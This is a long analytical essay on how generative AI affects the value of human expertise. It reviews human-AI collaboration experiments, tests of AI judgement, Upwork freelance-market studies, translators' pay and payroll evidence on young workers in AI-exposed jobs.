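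The percentage gains make the gap between weaker and stronger consultants look smaller than it was. With hypothetical starting scores of 4 and 6, gains of 43 and 17 per cent would give 5.7 and 7.0, leaving the stronger consultant well ahead. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also set a business case they chose because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI solved it, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to. The consultants who gained most from GPT-4 on the shoe tasks had presumably been relying on it, and doing the same on the business case was a mistake.

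In September 2025, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported productivity gains of 20–60 per cent in controlled trials and 15–30 per cent in workplaces. Weaker workers usually gained more on simple tasks, but the evidence on complex tasks was mixed, and more than 70 per cent of the experiments had used simple, well-defined tasks. People also did better with AI if they brought knowledge of the project and an accurate sense of their own abilities. *Who the Agent Rewards* contrasts the early results with newer research that it describes as finding returns to expertise. The newer research studies AI agents, which carry out whole pieces of work instead of suggesting text.

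### Trials that also ran the machine alone

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, all at MIT, pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, a machine alone and the two together. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved anything like a current model. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. It tended to beat the better of the two when the task was to create something, or when people were better than the machine. It tended to do worse when the task was to make a decision, or when the machine was better than people.

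In one of the pooled experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the machine 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, which is 4 points below the machine alone. In another, people identified birds in photographs. They were right 81 per cent of the time alone, the machine 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent, which is 17 points above the machine alone.

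Some simple arithmetic shows why it matters so much that the bird-watchers knew their subject. Suppose the machine is right a share *m* of the time. A person looks over its answers, corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones, and mistakenly changes a share *f* of the right ones. The person's added contribution is

(1 − *m*)*d* − *mf*

A reviewer who corrects half of a machine's errors and spoils 5 per cent of its correct answers adds 6 percentage points to its accuracy if the machine is right 80 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, the same reviewer adds only half a point, and at 95 per cent lowers accuracy by about 2 points, even though the reviewer's judgement is no worse. To improve on a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Few people are that discriminating, and even they can add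 at most 5 points. That contribution may still be worth a lot of money if errors are expensive.

Doctors using GPT-4 also did worse than GPT-4 alone in a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford. Fifty physicians worked through written case histories. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored about 90. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4 alone, because the researchers wrote its instructions carefully, while the doctors asked whatever occurred to them. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole 14-point difference, and the trial was partly measuring how well doctors question the model.

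*AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (Artificial Lawyer, 2025) reports a comparison of contract drafting in which average reliability scores were 56.7 per cent for lawyers alone, 57 for AI tools alone and 61.5 for lawyers using the tools. An ordinary experiment, without a machine-only score, would have shown only that AI improved the lawyers' work by 4.8 points. This one also showed that the lawyers improved the AI's work by 4.5 points, a useful but small gain for people who had ten years' experience on average (LawNext, 2025). The researchers concluded that the tools did well on standard clauses, while lawyers were better at interpreting instructions.

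The lawyers should probably be compared with the best AI tool rather than the average of all the tools, since a client would buy the best one. However, LawNext notes that the drafting was only of junior to intermediate difficulty, and lawyers might add more to harder contracts.

Whether the human or the machine goes first also seems to matter. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which business professors at New York University and Emory University tested advertisements for beauty products on real consumers. Ads created entirely by AI raised the click rate by 19 per cent. Ads that human experts created and AI then edited did worse than the experts' unedited ads. An editor, human or AI, has to work within someone else's idea, so the study may understate what the experts could have added by choosing among the AI's ads instead.

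In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data-science problems that were outside the consultants' own skills and that ChatGPT could not solve alone. On three tasks, consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it but lower than professional data scientists. The consultants and ChatGPT together thus made some progress on work that neither could do alone. Afterwards, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were no better than the others at answering technical questions without it.

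A result of this kind dates quickly, because the next model may solve the same problems without help. Every figure here is measured against a model's performance on its own, which keeps changing, and the trials from 2024 and 2025 used models several generations behind the current ones. The difference Vaccaro and colleagues found between creative work and decisions may also have reversed since they collected their data.

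### Three months with patent lawyers

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested experienced patent-drafting lawyers with and without an AI tool. The wording of a patent's claims decides what the patent protects, and learning to write claims takes years of supervised practice.

*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the experiment, describes its design. Google invited 24 law firms that regularly handle its patents, and 11 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 90 of the 133 lawyers to use InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool that could rewrite passages, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 worked without generative AI until the trial ended.

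After about ten days, and again after about ninety, every lawyer drafted part of a patent from a fictional inventor's notes. Only the first group could use InFlow for these drafts. At the end, everyone also corrected an AI-written patent draft full of errors, without using AI. Lawyers call this redlining. A reviewer has to catch words like "must" and "essential" because they can narrow a patent needlessly. Two lawyers from an outside firm scored each piece without knowing who had used the tool.

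Drafts written with InFlow scored 0.34 standard deviations higher at ten days and 0.38 higher at ninety. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and the first figure would move a typical lawyer up by about ten places in a hundred.) Lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved more than their seniors, as in the experiments of 2023. The redlining results were different. Seniors who had been using InFlow scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not, while juniors showed no average gain. The juniors' scores also spread out, with more strong results and more weak ones, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*

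In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor called the tool "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". In his view, only people who already understood the work well could use the tool to get better at it. That would weaken the interchangeability argument, which assumes that old skills stop mattering, because here an old skill helped people get better at the work that remained, correcting a machine's draft.

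The finding about juniors, however, rests on very few people. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the redlining, and Park reports that 24 of these were juniors, of whom seven had worked without InFlow. A rough calculation from those headcounts gives a margin of error of nearly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the trial could easily have missed a junior gain as large as the senior one. The senior result is more reliable because it comes from 67 lawyers, but the contrast that made the headlines depends on both results.

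Google was also heavily involved in the study. Lichtenberg reports that it conducted the research, paid the direct costs and employed all six of Autor's co-authors. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that the firms already did patent work for Google and that the trial tested one custom tool. A sponsor hoping for flattering results would not have chosen to publish the result about juniors, but it would be good for someone else to repeat the trial.

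The trial cannot show how much a lawyer adds to InFlow's work because it did not test InFlow without a lawyer. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the plan registered before the trial, lists only two groups, lawyers with the tool and lawyers without it. The juniors came closer to the seniors when both had InFlow, which could mean that each added a little to a good draft or that each fixed a bad one. Remarks at an October 2026 conference suggest the first. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. The remarks were not a study and came from people at companies that sell AI, but they give some idea of how a machine-only group might have scored.

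### Whether judgement is the part that remains

If machines can write patents, people may still add the ability to tell good ones from bad ones. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released a paper that seemed to establish this for a few months. It reported that an AI tool for proposing new materials had raised discoveries by 44 per cent among roughly a thousand scientists in an unnamed company's laboratory. According to the paper, the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and the difference came from skill at judging the AI's suggestions.

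People cited the paper as proof that judgement becomes the valuable part of a job once machines supply the ideas. In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper, saying the university had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. Autor, who had praised the paper, said the same. Its numbers are not evidence for or against the claim, and arguments from that winter that depend on them need other support.

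*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) offers limited evidence from a much smaller study of 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science. They all used the same AI agent on a test that a large American company gives to job applicants, and talked through their work as they did it. Those who handed more over to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less as a result.

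A manager who counted completed answers would have ranked the experts low, because they contributed by rejecting answers. Only a measure that penalised wrong answers would capture that contribution. With 20 participants, the pattern is suggestive at best, though it is consistent with the consultants' difficulty with the business case that GPT-4 got wrong.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgement more directly by examining whether AI could choose between proposals for research on AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and on which the experts were confident.

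The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60 per cent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would have agreed with the experts in 77 per cent. Random guessing would match them in 50 per cent, and the margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so it is doubtful whether Fable 5 did much better than guessing, and fairly clear that it did worse than human researchers.

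Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, as they seem to be, it agreed with the experts on only about four of the other 18, much worse than chance. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Developers can probably correct a consistent mistake like this more easily than they can teach a model good judgement from nothing.

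Newer models have not yet closed the gap. In November 2026 Sarah Wang repeated the test with three of them in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored at about chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Machines do this task of pure judgement badly and experts do it better, which fits the remaining-work claim.

The human score is as open to doubt as the machine's. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement reached 68 per cent after they had talked and Baig and colleagues had dropped the less confident choices, and 77 per cent once the close calls were also removed. So on an ordinary pair of proposals, an expert working alone was barely better than a coin toss at predicting what another expert would prefer. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing, so the test measures agreement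 rather than correctness, and experts who share a taste could all be wrong.

This is awkward for anyone hoping to be paid for judgement in general. A worker may well have better judgement than a machine, but when experts disagree this much, a client can't easily tell whose is better. This is also only one kind of judgement, and an unusually vague one. Experts agree more about whether a patent claim is too narrow or a table uses the wrong data, and feedback on those questions comes sooner, so machines are likely to learn that kind of judgement first.

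Software development shows how people use judgement in daily work when machines already do most of the drafting. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. In one sense this is a large role for people, since most of the changes would not have gone through without them.

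However, the 88 per cent counts changes in which somebody took part, regardless of how much that person did. A one-line instruction counts the same as a day spent redesigning the program. If people did a tenth of the work on each change they took part in and none on the others, they would be doing less than 9 per cent of all the work, which is about the share in Amodei's remark. The figure also can't show whether those people were hard to replace, because any competent engineer might have been able to give the same instruction.

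Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, have better evidence that human review limits output. They used records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared firms that had just adopted a tool with firms that had not yet done so (a difference-in-differences design) and found that both AI assistants and AI agents made coding more productive. But this gain did not fully carry through to finished software. After firms adopted agents, each piece of code took longer to review, reviewers made more comments, and more of the code needed revision.

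Reviewing is therefore a bottleneck task in these firms, much as O-ring models would predict. Reviewers gain a premium only if the queue is long because few people can see what is wrong with the code. If it is long because agents produce more code than the staff have hours to read, a firm can shorten it by moving more people into reviewing or by having another AI do the first check. The rise in revisions suggests that the agents' code contained more faults, but it fits either explanation.

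## What buyers pay for in freelance markets

Payroll data make it hard to tell how much extra a firm would pay for a reviewer who can spot problems in an AI's code, because salaries change only about once a year and cover reviewing together with meetings, mentoring and other work. On freelance platforms, clients buy something much closer to a single task. On Upwork, one of the largest, a client posts a job or searches for people, reads their profiles and hires one of them, often for a few days. Each profile shows the freelancer's training, past work, client ratings and hourly rate. Clients choose among many people who offer much the same service, and can hire someone else the next week.

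Data from these platforms can test the interchangeability argument. If skill at a task stops earning a premium once a cheap machine does the task well, freelancers with impressive profiles should lose their advantage in winning contracts. If workers who no longer differ compete on price, cheaper freelancers should win more contracts. Employees are a worse test because they have notice periods and sometimes have bargaining power from knowledge their employer depends on, like a cook who knows the recipes. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, three economists who study Upwork, add that ordinary employment contracts are too rigid to adjust quickly, so early effects of AI may not appear in employment statistics.

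A copywriter can use ChatGPT to write faster, but clients can also use it instead of hiring a copywriter. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes freelancers in Bangladesh who are in this position. They also depend on clients in wealthier countries and find work on platforms where job seekers far outnumber jobs.

### Fifty thousand Upwork profiles

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, provide the most direct test of what Fukui and colleagues' model predicts when technology makes output depend less on who does the work. They collected every searchable Upwork profile in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a speciality. These freelancers won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Counting each freelancer's quarters separately, more than half had no new contracts.

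Siddiq and Zhang sorted what a client can see into four groups: self-presentation (the freelancer's title, description and skill tags), credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), reputation (ratings, written feedback and platform badges) and price (the posted hourly rate). They call the first three human capital signals, because a client can use them to guess at ability before hiring. They turned the text into embeddings, as Autor and Thompson did with task descriptions, so that they didn't have to decide in advance which degrees or skills matter.

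For each quarter, they then fitted a formula that uses the four groups of information to predict how many contracts a freelancer wins. They tested it only on freelancers whose records they had not used to fit it. The formula accounts for about a third of the variation, so hiring also depends heavily on things outside the profile, such as cover letters, search rankings and luck.

Siddiq and Zhang then measured how much each group contributes to the prediction using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Leaving out one group to see how much worse the formula does would be misleading, because the groups can overlap. Someone with an impressive portfolio may well have good ratings too. As a made-up example with two groups, suppose the formula gives a freelancer a score of 0.65 with no information, 0.95 with the profile alone, 0.75 with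 the price alone and 1.00 with both. The profile adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes after the price, so its share is the average, 0.275. The price adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes after the profile, so its share is 0.075. The two shares add up to 0.35, the full difference between the score with no information and the score with both groups.

Finally, they compared specialities by AI exposure, using Eloundou and colleagues' estimate of the share of tasks for which a language model alone could cut the time needed by at least half. Translation has the highest score on Upwork, at 0.8, and audio production scores zero. The figures below are difference-in-differences estimates of how much more each measure changed after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed speciality than in an unexposed one.

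| | Since ChatGPT | Last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of the three human capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of strong profiles over weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of dearer freelancers over cheaper ones | −3.2% | −7.9% |

All five effects were larger in the year to March 2026 than over the whole period, so the market was still changing more than three years after ChatGPT came out.

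### What the falling contribution measures

The second and third rows are the study's main result, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The four shares have to add up to the predicted number of contracts, so if contracts in exposed specialities fall by 7 per cent, the shares must together fall by about as much, however much clients value a degree. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this, but argue that the interesting result is how the fall divides up. It could have landed on any of the four groups, they point out, but it fell almost evenly on the three human capital signals while the share for price rose.

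Falling demand for some trades could also explain that pattern, because a profile reveals a person's trade as well as their ability. In the data, a freelancer works in the same broad category as the person with the most similar self-description 57.5 per cent of the time, against 18.6 per cent for a random pair. Job titles and the names of past contracts presumably reveal the trade as well. If clients bought fewer translations, a formula that includes the word "translator" would predict fewer contracts for people who use that word, and the contribution of their profiles would fall, even if every remaining client judged translators exactly as before. An hourly rate reveals much less about a person's trade, so its contribution would fall less.

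The figure for price is also an average of positive and negative numbers. If a cheap translator's rate adds 0.1 to one prediction and an expensive translator's rate takes 0.1 from another, the average is zero. If clients began to care twice as much about price, the figures would be plus and minus 0.2 and the average would still be zero, so the average doesn't measure how much clients care about price. The rise of 1.1 per cent means that, compared with other trades, the rates people charge in exposed trades are associated with more contracts than before. That could happen just because exposed trades are cheap and cheap freelancers were gaining everywhere.

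### Whether cheaper freelancers gained

The tests in the last two rows of the table avoid this problem because they use contract counts instead of dividing up a prediction. In the first, Siddiq and Zhang split freelancers in half by how many contracts their human capital signals predicted before ChatGPT. The stronger half then lost some of its lead in the exposed specialities. This measure of profile strength has a correlation of 0.71 with the number of contracts a freelancer was winning, so the test is close to checking whether busy freelancers became less busy.

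The second test splits freelancers into two halves by hourly rate. Before ChatGPT, the higher-priced half won more contracts. If clients had started to rely more on high prices as a sign of quality, that half should have increased its lead in exposed work. Its lead shrank instead. The change is distinguishable from zero in the last year, but not over the whole period. This is the study's best evidence for competition on price. It is separate from the first test because freelancers with strong profiles are hardly more likely than others to charge high rates.

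UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes the last figure as a 7.9 per cent increase in contracts won by cheaper workers, but it is a narrowing of the gap between them and more expensive workers. If the more expensive half won 120 contracts for every 100 won by the cheaper half, a change of this size would leave it still ahead, with about 110.

Siddiq and Zhang also ran a check that makes their results less certain. They shuffled the exposure scores at random among the 102 specialities 2,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. If shuffled scores often produce an effect as big as the real ones do, the real effect may be luck. About 35 per cent of the shuffles did so for the lead of strong profiles, and about 41 per cent for the lead of more expensive freelancers. In the last year the figures were 17 and 12 per cent. The shuffles produced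 both effects at this size 4.4 per cent of the time over the whole period and 0.5 per cent of the time in the last year. Neither test alone ties the change firmly to AI, but the two together make a reasonable case, mostly because of the final year.

The profiles all come from March 2026, so they leave out freelancers who had already closed their accounts, probably including many of those who lost the most work. The snapshot ranks people by price well enough, because where actual hourly pay is available, one person's rate varies by about $8 over time, compared with about $46 between people. But one posted rate per person isn't enough to show whether freelancers cut their prices to win work, which is what most people mean by competing on price. For the 61 per cent of contracts with a fixed fee, the hourly rate is only a guide to what the client paid.

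The study also lacks the job postings, so it can't show whether clients' preferences changed or the clients themselves did. If firms that used to hire the best copywriters now write their own copy with AI, while small shops still hire whoever is cheap, strong profiles would lose their lead even though no client's preferences had changed.

The 2023 exposure scores are zero for graphic design and 0.05 for most software development. Image generators and AI coding tools have since become good at much of that work. The supposedly unaffected comparison group therefore includes people who were probably losing business to AI, which would make the estimates too small.

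Even taken at face value, the losses are modest. The average freelancer in the sample has about a third of the maximum exposure, which implies losing a little over 2 per cent of contracts.

### Fewer jobs and more bidders

Hui, Reshef and Zhou found a similar result earlier, using data from the first six to eight months after new AI tools came out. They compared freelancers in exposed occupations, such as copyediting and proofreading, with those in less affected ones, such as data entry and video editing. According to Brookings, the exposed group won 2 per cent fewer contracts a month and earned 5 per cent less, so the average contract must have been worth about 3 per cent less. Designers lost about as much after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022. The two sets of tools came out at different times and affected different people, so a general slump in freelancing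 is an unlikely cause.

Within the same occupation, freelancers with the best records lost the most. This is a real-market example of the interchangeability argument. A possible reason is that AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones, as the early experiments found. The agreement between the two studies is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems because both use Upwork.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research on the jobs instead of the people. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that postings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent compared with more manual jobs, and postings for image creation by 17 per cent. Teutloff and colleagues found large falls for writing and translation, steepest for short jobs. For work that complements AI, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for experienced freelancers and fell for novices. So a good track record seems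 to have lost value where AI does the task itself and gained value where clients need someone to build things with AI.

When jobs disappear, competition for the remaining ones depends on how many freelancers leave too. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses data on every job posting and bid on a large platform from September 2021 to August 2023. In the areas closest to what language models do, both postings and bids fell, but bids fell less. For example, if jobs drop from 100 to 80 and bids from 1,000 to 900, each job attracts 11 bidders instead of 10. A client with more offers to compare can bargain harder, even if the bidders are as good as before.

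Bids held up best in programming. Existing freelancers from other fields were moving in, because ChatGPT let them write code they could not write before and the average programming job paid $345, against $239 for other work. Moving raised their earnings. Freelancers who already had the best ratings and earned the most per bid led the move, which goes against the idea that a machine makes old skills irrelevant. They had lost part of their advantage in their old work but carried some of it into programming. The newcomers also added competition for existing programmers, in a field where demand was falling too. The data end well before AI agents could write whole programs, so the same move may pay less now.

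Shun Yiu, Robert Seamans and Manav Raj followed 312,143 freelancers on a global platform. Knowledge at Wharton reports that total contracts and earnings stayed steady, while freelancers who had been there before ChatGPT sent 51 to 62 per cent fewer bids. Totals could stay steady even if exposed trades such as copywriting lost work, provided other trades gained it. Copywriters and translators were the most likely to switch to a different category. In software and data work, which attracted many new bidders, skilled incumbents bid for proportionally fewer jobs worth over $1,000. A more recent summary of the same research describes the freelancers most exposed to AI as moving towards higher-value contracts, so whether freelancers move towards higher- or lower-value work may depend on their trade.

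A freelancer's most serious rival may be the client's own subscription to an AI model. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, Stevens's employer, which handles payments for thousands of American firms. Among firms that hired through freelance platforms in early 2022, the platforms' share of total spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share spent on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that used a platform in spring 2022 spent nothing on one three years later.

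Stevens estimates that for every dollar they cut from freelance platforms, the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent about 3 cents more on AI, and the next group of firms spent 30 cents more. Hardly any freelancer can charge less than that. Some of the drop in freelance spending would have happened anyway, because he picked firms that were hiring freelancers at the start, and a firm that needs a logo one year may not need another the next. His figures also leave out the time employees spend using the AI. Total spending on the platforms began to shrink only in the second half of 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT appeared, so the switch was slower than the shares suggest.

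### Larger projects at the same hourly rate

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) gives the most optimistic account of these markets. Chin, Kala and colleagues work at OpenAI and at Upwork, which runs one of the markets, and they used their employers' data on job postings and ChatGPT conversations. Both companies would benefit if people believed that AI creates freelance work. Outsiders also can't check the figures as they could in a study of public profiles.

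According to earlier Upwork research quoted by Chin and colleagues, demand is growing for complex work in which people supervise and correct AI, while simple tasks done with AI are becoming more common and less lucrative. Their own report compares job postings that involve AI with others in the same category and month, and does not measure that growth. Fixed budgets for AI-related projects are about 52 per cent higher. On AI-related hourly contracts, freelancers work 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, but the hourly rate on offer is only 1.5 per cent higher.

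In this market at least, buyers are buying more hours of the work that remains, at only a slightly higher rate. Forty-one per cent more hours at that rate comes to about 43 per cent more money, which is most of the difference in budgets. If the remaining skills had become vastly more valuable, as Beck thought his had, some of that value should appear in the rate, unless many people have them. The result looks more like the consultant who finds clients to fill 36 free hours. But it applies to people who can do AI-related projects, and a copyeditor who has lost work may not be one of them.

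These projects also combine tasks in new ways, such as building a chatbot and connecting it to a company's software, or generating a video and then editing it. They average 3.35 distinct tasks, barely more than the 3.19 in other projects. But 8.4 per cent of the task pairs in AI-related postings had been rare before generative AI, compared with 2.4 per cent elsewhere. This is some evidence for strong bundles, because clients could have split these projects among several people.

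According to the same report, postings on Upwork fell overall between early 2023 and 2025, and content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast. Content writing makes up 14.5 per cent of the sampled ChatGPT conversations and 1.3 per cent of Upwork postings. Video and animation, which few people ask ChatGPT for, grew its share of postings by about a third. Of 63 categories, 43 either lost share where people use ChatGPT heavily or gained it where they don't. Web development is an exception. It lost more share in the past year than any other category, although it accounts for under half a per cent of the conversations. One likely reason is that the sample covers ordinary consumer accounts, while programmers mostly use AI through specialised coding tools.

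### Translators

Translation is a useful trade to examine because no speciality on Upwork has a higher exposure score and machine translation was already useful before ChatGPT. Much of translators' work has become post-editing, which means correcting a machine's translation. In principle, this fits the remaining-work claim well, because the machine does most of the job and a person who knows both languages corrects its mistakes.

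Buyers don't pay for post-editing, the correction of machine translations, as they would for a scarce skill. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, surveyed 176 freelance translators in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland between June 2024 and January 2025. Translation agencies in Belgium paid an average of €0.10 a word for translating and €0.06 for post-editing. At those rates, a translator who earned €250 a day by translating 2,500 words has to post-edit about 4,200 words to earn the same. Agencies also took discounts on 81 per cent of the post-editing work paid by the word, for passages that translation software recognises from earlier texts.

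A Japanese translator works through the same trade-off in 翻訳個人事業主の仕事's *AIを使って安く大量に訳す。それが翻訳者の生き残る道なのでしょうか？* (2026), a blog post that asks whether translating cheaply and in bulk with AI is the way for translators to survive. A translator who doubles their output from 2,500 to 5,000 words a day and accepts a 30 per cent lower rate earns 40 per cent more. But this requires twice as much work to come in, and other translators, agencies and clients can all do the same. If clients see no great difference in quality, they will compare prices and delivery times. This is the interchangeability argument made by a working translator, and it matches Beck's worry about his punchy sentence.

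Most figures for the volume of translation work show a decline. The European Language Industry Survey, summarised by Girletti and Lefer, recorded an overall fall in both work and prices among freelancers for the first time in 2024. In the 2025 edition, more than half of agencies' projects involved machine translation, 57 per cent of freelancers said they earned enough from freelancing, and 23 per cent were thinking of leaving the profession. The share of translators with under two years' experience who saw the profession as a viable long-term career had dropped from 69 to 41 per cent in a year. By contrast, only 35.5 per cent of the 600 respondents to a 2024 European Language Council survey reported less work, and about 70 per cent said their rates had held steady or risen, though a steady rate is a cut after inflation. These surveys reach people who are still translating, so they probably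 understate the losses, and none tracks the same person's income over time.

Swiss translators were doing much better than Belgian ones, although the same software is available in both countries. Sixty per cent of the Swiss were satisfied with their income, against 38 per cent of the Belgians. When Swiss translators worked directly for a client, they charged about 94 francs an hour for post-editing machine translations and 90 francs for revising human ones, so post-editing can pay as well as revision. Some of the gap between the countries comes from higher Swiss prices and wages, and from the greater experience of the Swiss translators in the survey.

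The type of buyer also differs: among translators who offered post-editing, 60 per cent in Switzerland did it for direct clients, compared with 16 per cent in Belgium, where 80 per cent did it for agencies. Belgian agencies mostly pay by the word, which makes translators' work easy to compare. Most translators in both countries said hourly pay would suit post-editing better because it reflects how bad the machine's draft is. Swiss translators also had little protection from cheaper rivals, and several complained of competition from abroad.

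Many translators may also differ from one another more than their clients realise. At least 74 per cent of the translators in Girletti and Lefer's survey specialised in a field, most often law or medicine. But 翻訳個人事業主の仕事 cites a survey, described in an article from a British professional body, in which only 11 per cent of translators mentioned a specialism when they introduced themselves. The two surveys covered different groups, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. A client who needs a drug trial translated, and sees only a language pair and a price per word, has little reason to pay more for the translator who knows medicine.

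## Wages, payrolls and job advertisements

A translation agency can offer less per word next week, but few employers cut salaries. If automation reduces salaried workers' value to the tasks machines cannot yet do, the evidence should appear more slowly than on Upwork, and in more than one place. Workers who are good at those tasks should be getting bigger rises than before. Other workers should be getting smaller rises, new recruits should be starting on lower pay, or firms should be hiring fewer recruits.

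Payrolls do not record how good anyone is at the work machines cannot yet do, so economists use stand-ins such as age, seniority, schooling and years since leaving school. A 24-year-old analyst has had little time to learn which clients to worry about, and the claim would put most such people among those who can compete only on price. These stand-ins are crude because sorting people by age would hide a widening pay gap between the best and worst analysts of the same age.

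### Young workers in exposed jobs

ADP, which runs the payrolls of about one in six American workers, has some of the most up-to-date payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

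Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. These changes produce the study's headline figure, that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 per cent, against 6 per cent for the whole sample.

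Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop has been at least as large in exposed occupations as in others. When the rest of a team can absorb a junior's work, one would expect a firm to leave posts empty as they fall vacant rather than dismiss anyone.

Pay hardly changed. Starting pay for newly hired young people, adjusted for inflation, shows no obvious relationship with exposure. Young people who stayed with the same employer got somewhat smaller rises in exposed jobs, but so did their older colleagues. This fits poorly with the interchangeability argument, because workers who compete on pay should be accepting lower offers. Firms may dislike lowering their pay scales even for newcomers, in which case weaker demand for beginners means fewer offers at the old salary. The figures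 also cover only base pay, leaving out bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

How people use AI seems to matter more than how much they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by whether people mostly have Claude do tasks for them or work on tasks with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in having Claude do tasks is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower, and this association weakens steadily with age. Among workers in their forties, the same increase in working with Claude is associated with growth about 2 points higher. This age pattern is roughly what we would expect if automation reduced workers' value to the tasks machines cannot yet do, though the evidence is about employment, not pay.

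Other sources show the same pattern, though mostly a weaker one. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. In ADP's records it is 13 points for the same period. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where much knowledge work is done, the gaps are 21 and 23 points. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses another national survey and finds a relative fall of about 13 per cent for young workers in exposed jobs, because their number hardly changed while others grew.

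### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

A chart that Lodefalk (2026) mentions shows American share prices rising by more than 70 per cent from November 2022 while job openings fell by more than 30 per cent. Many people who shared it blamed AI for the drop in openings, but the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022, and firms that borrow to grow usually hire less when borrowing gets more expensive.

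Interest rates do not explain the ADP gap well. Occupations sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, the shortfall of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations stayed at 18 points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected software firms and consultancies.

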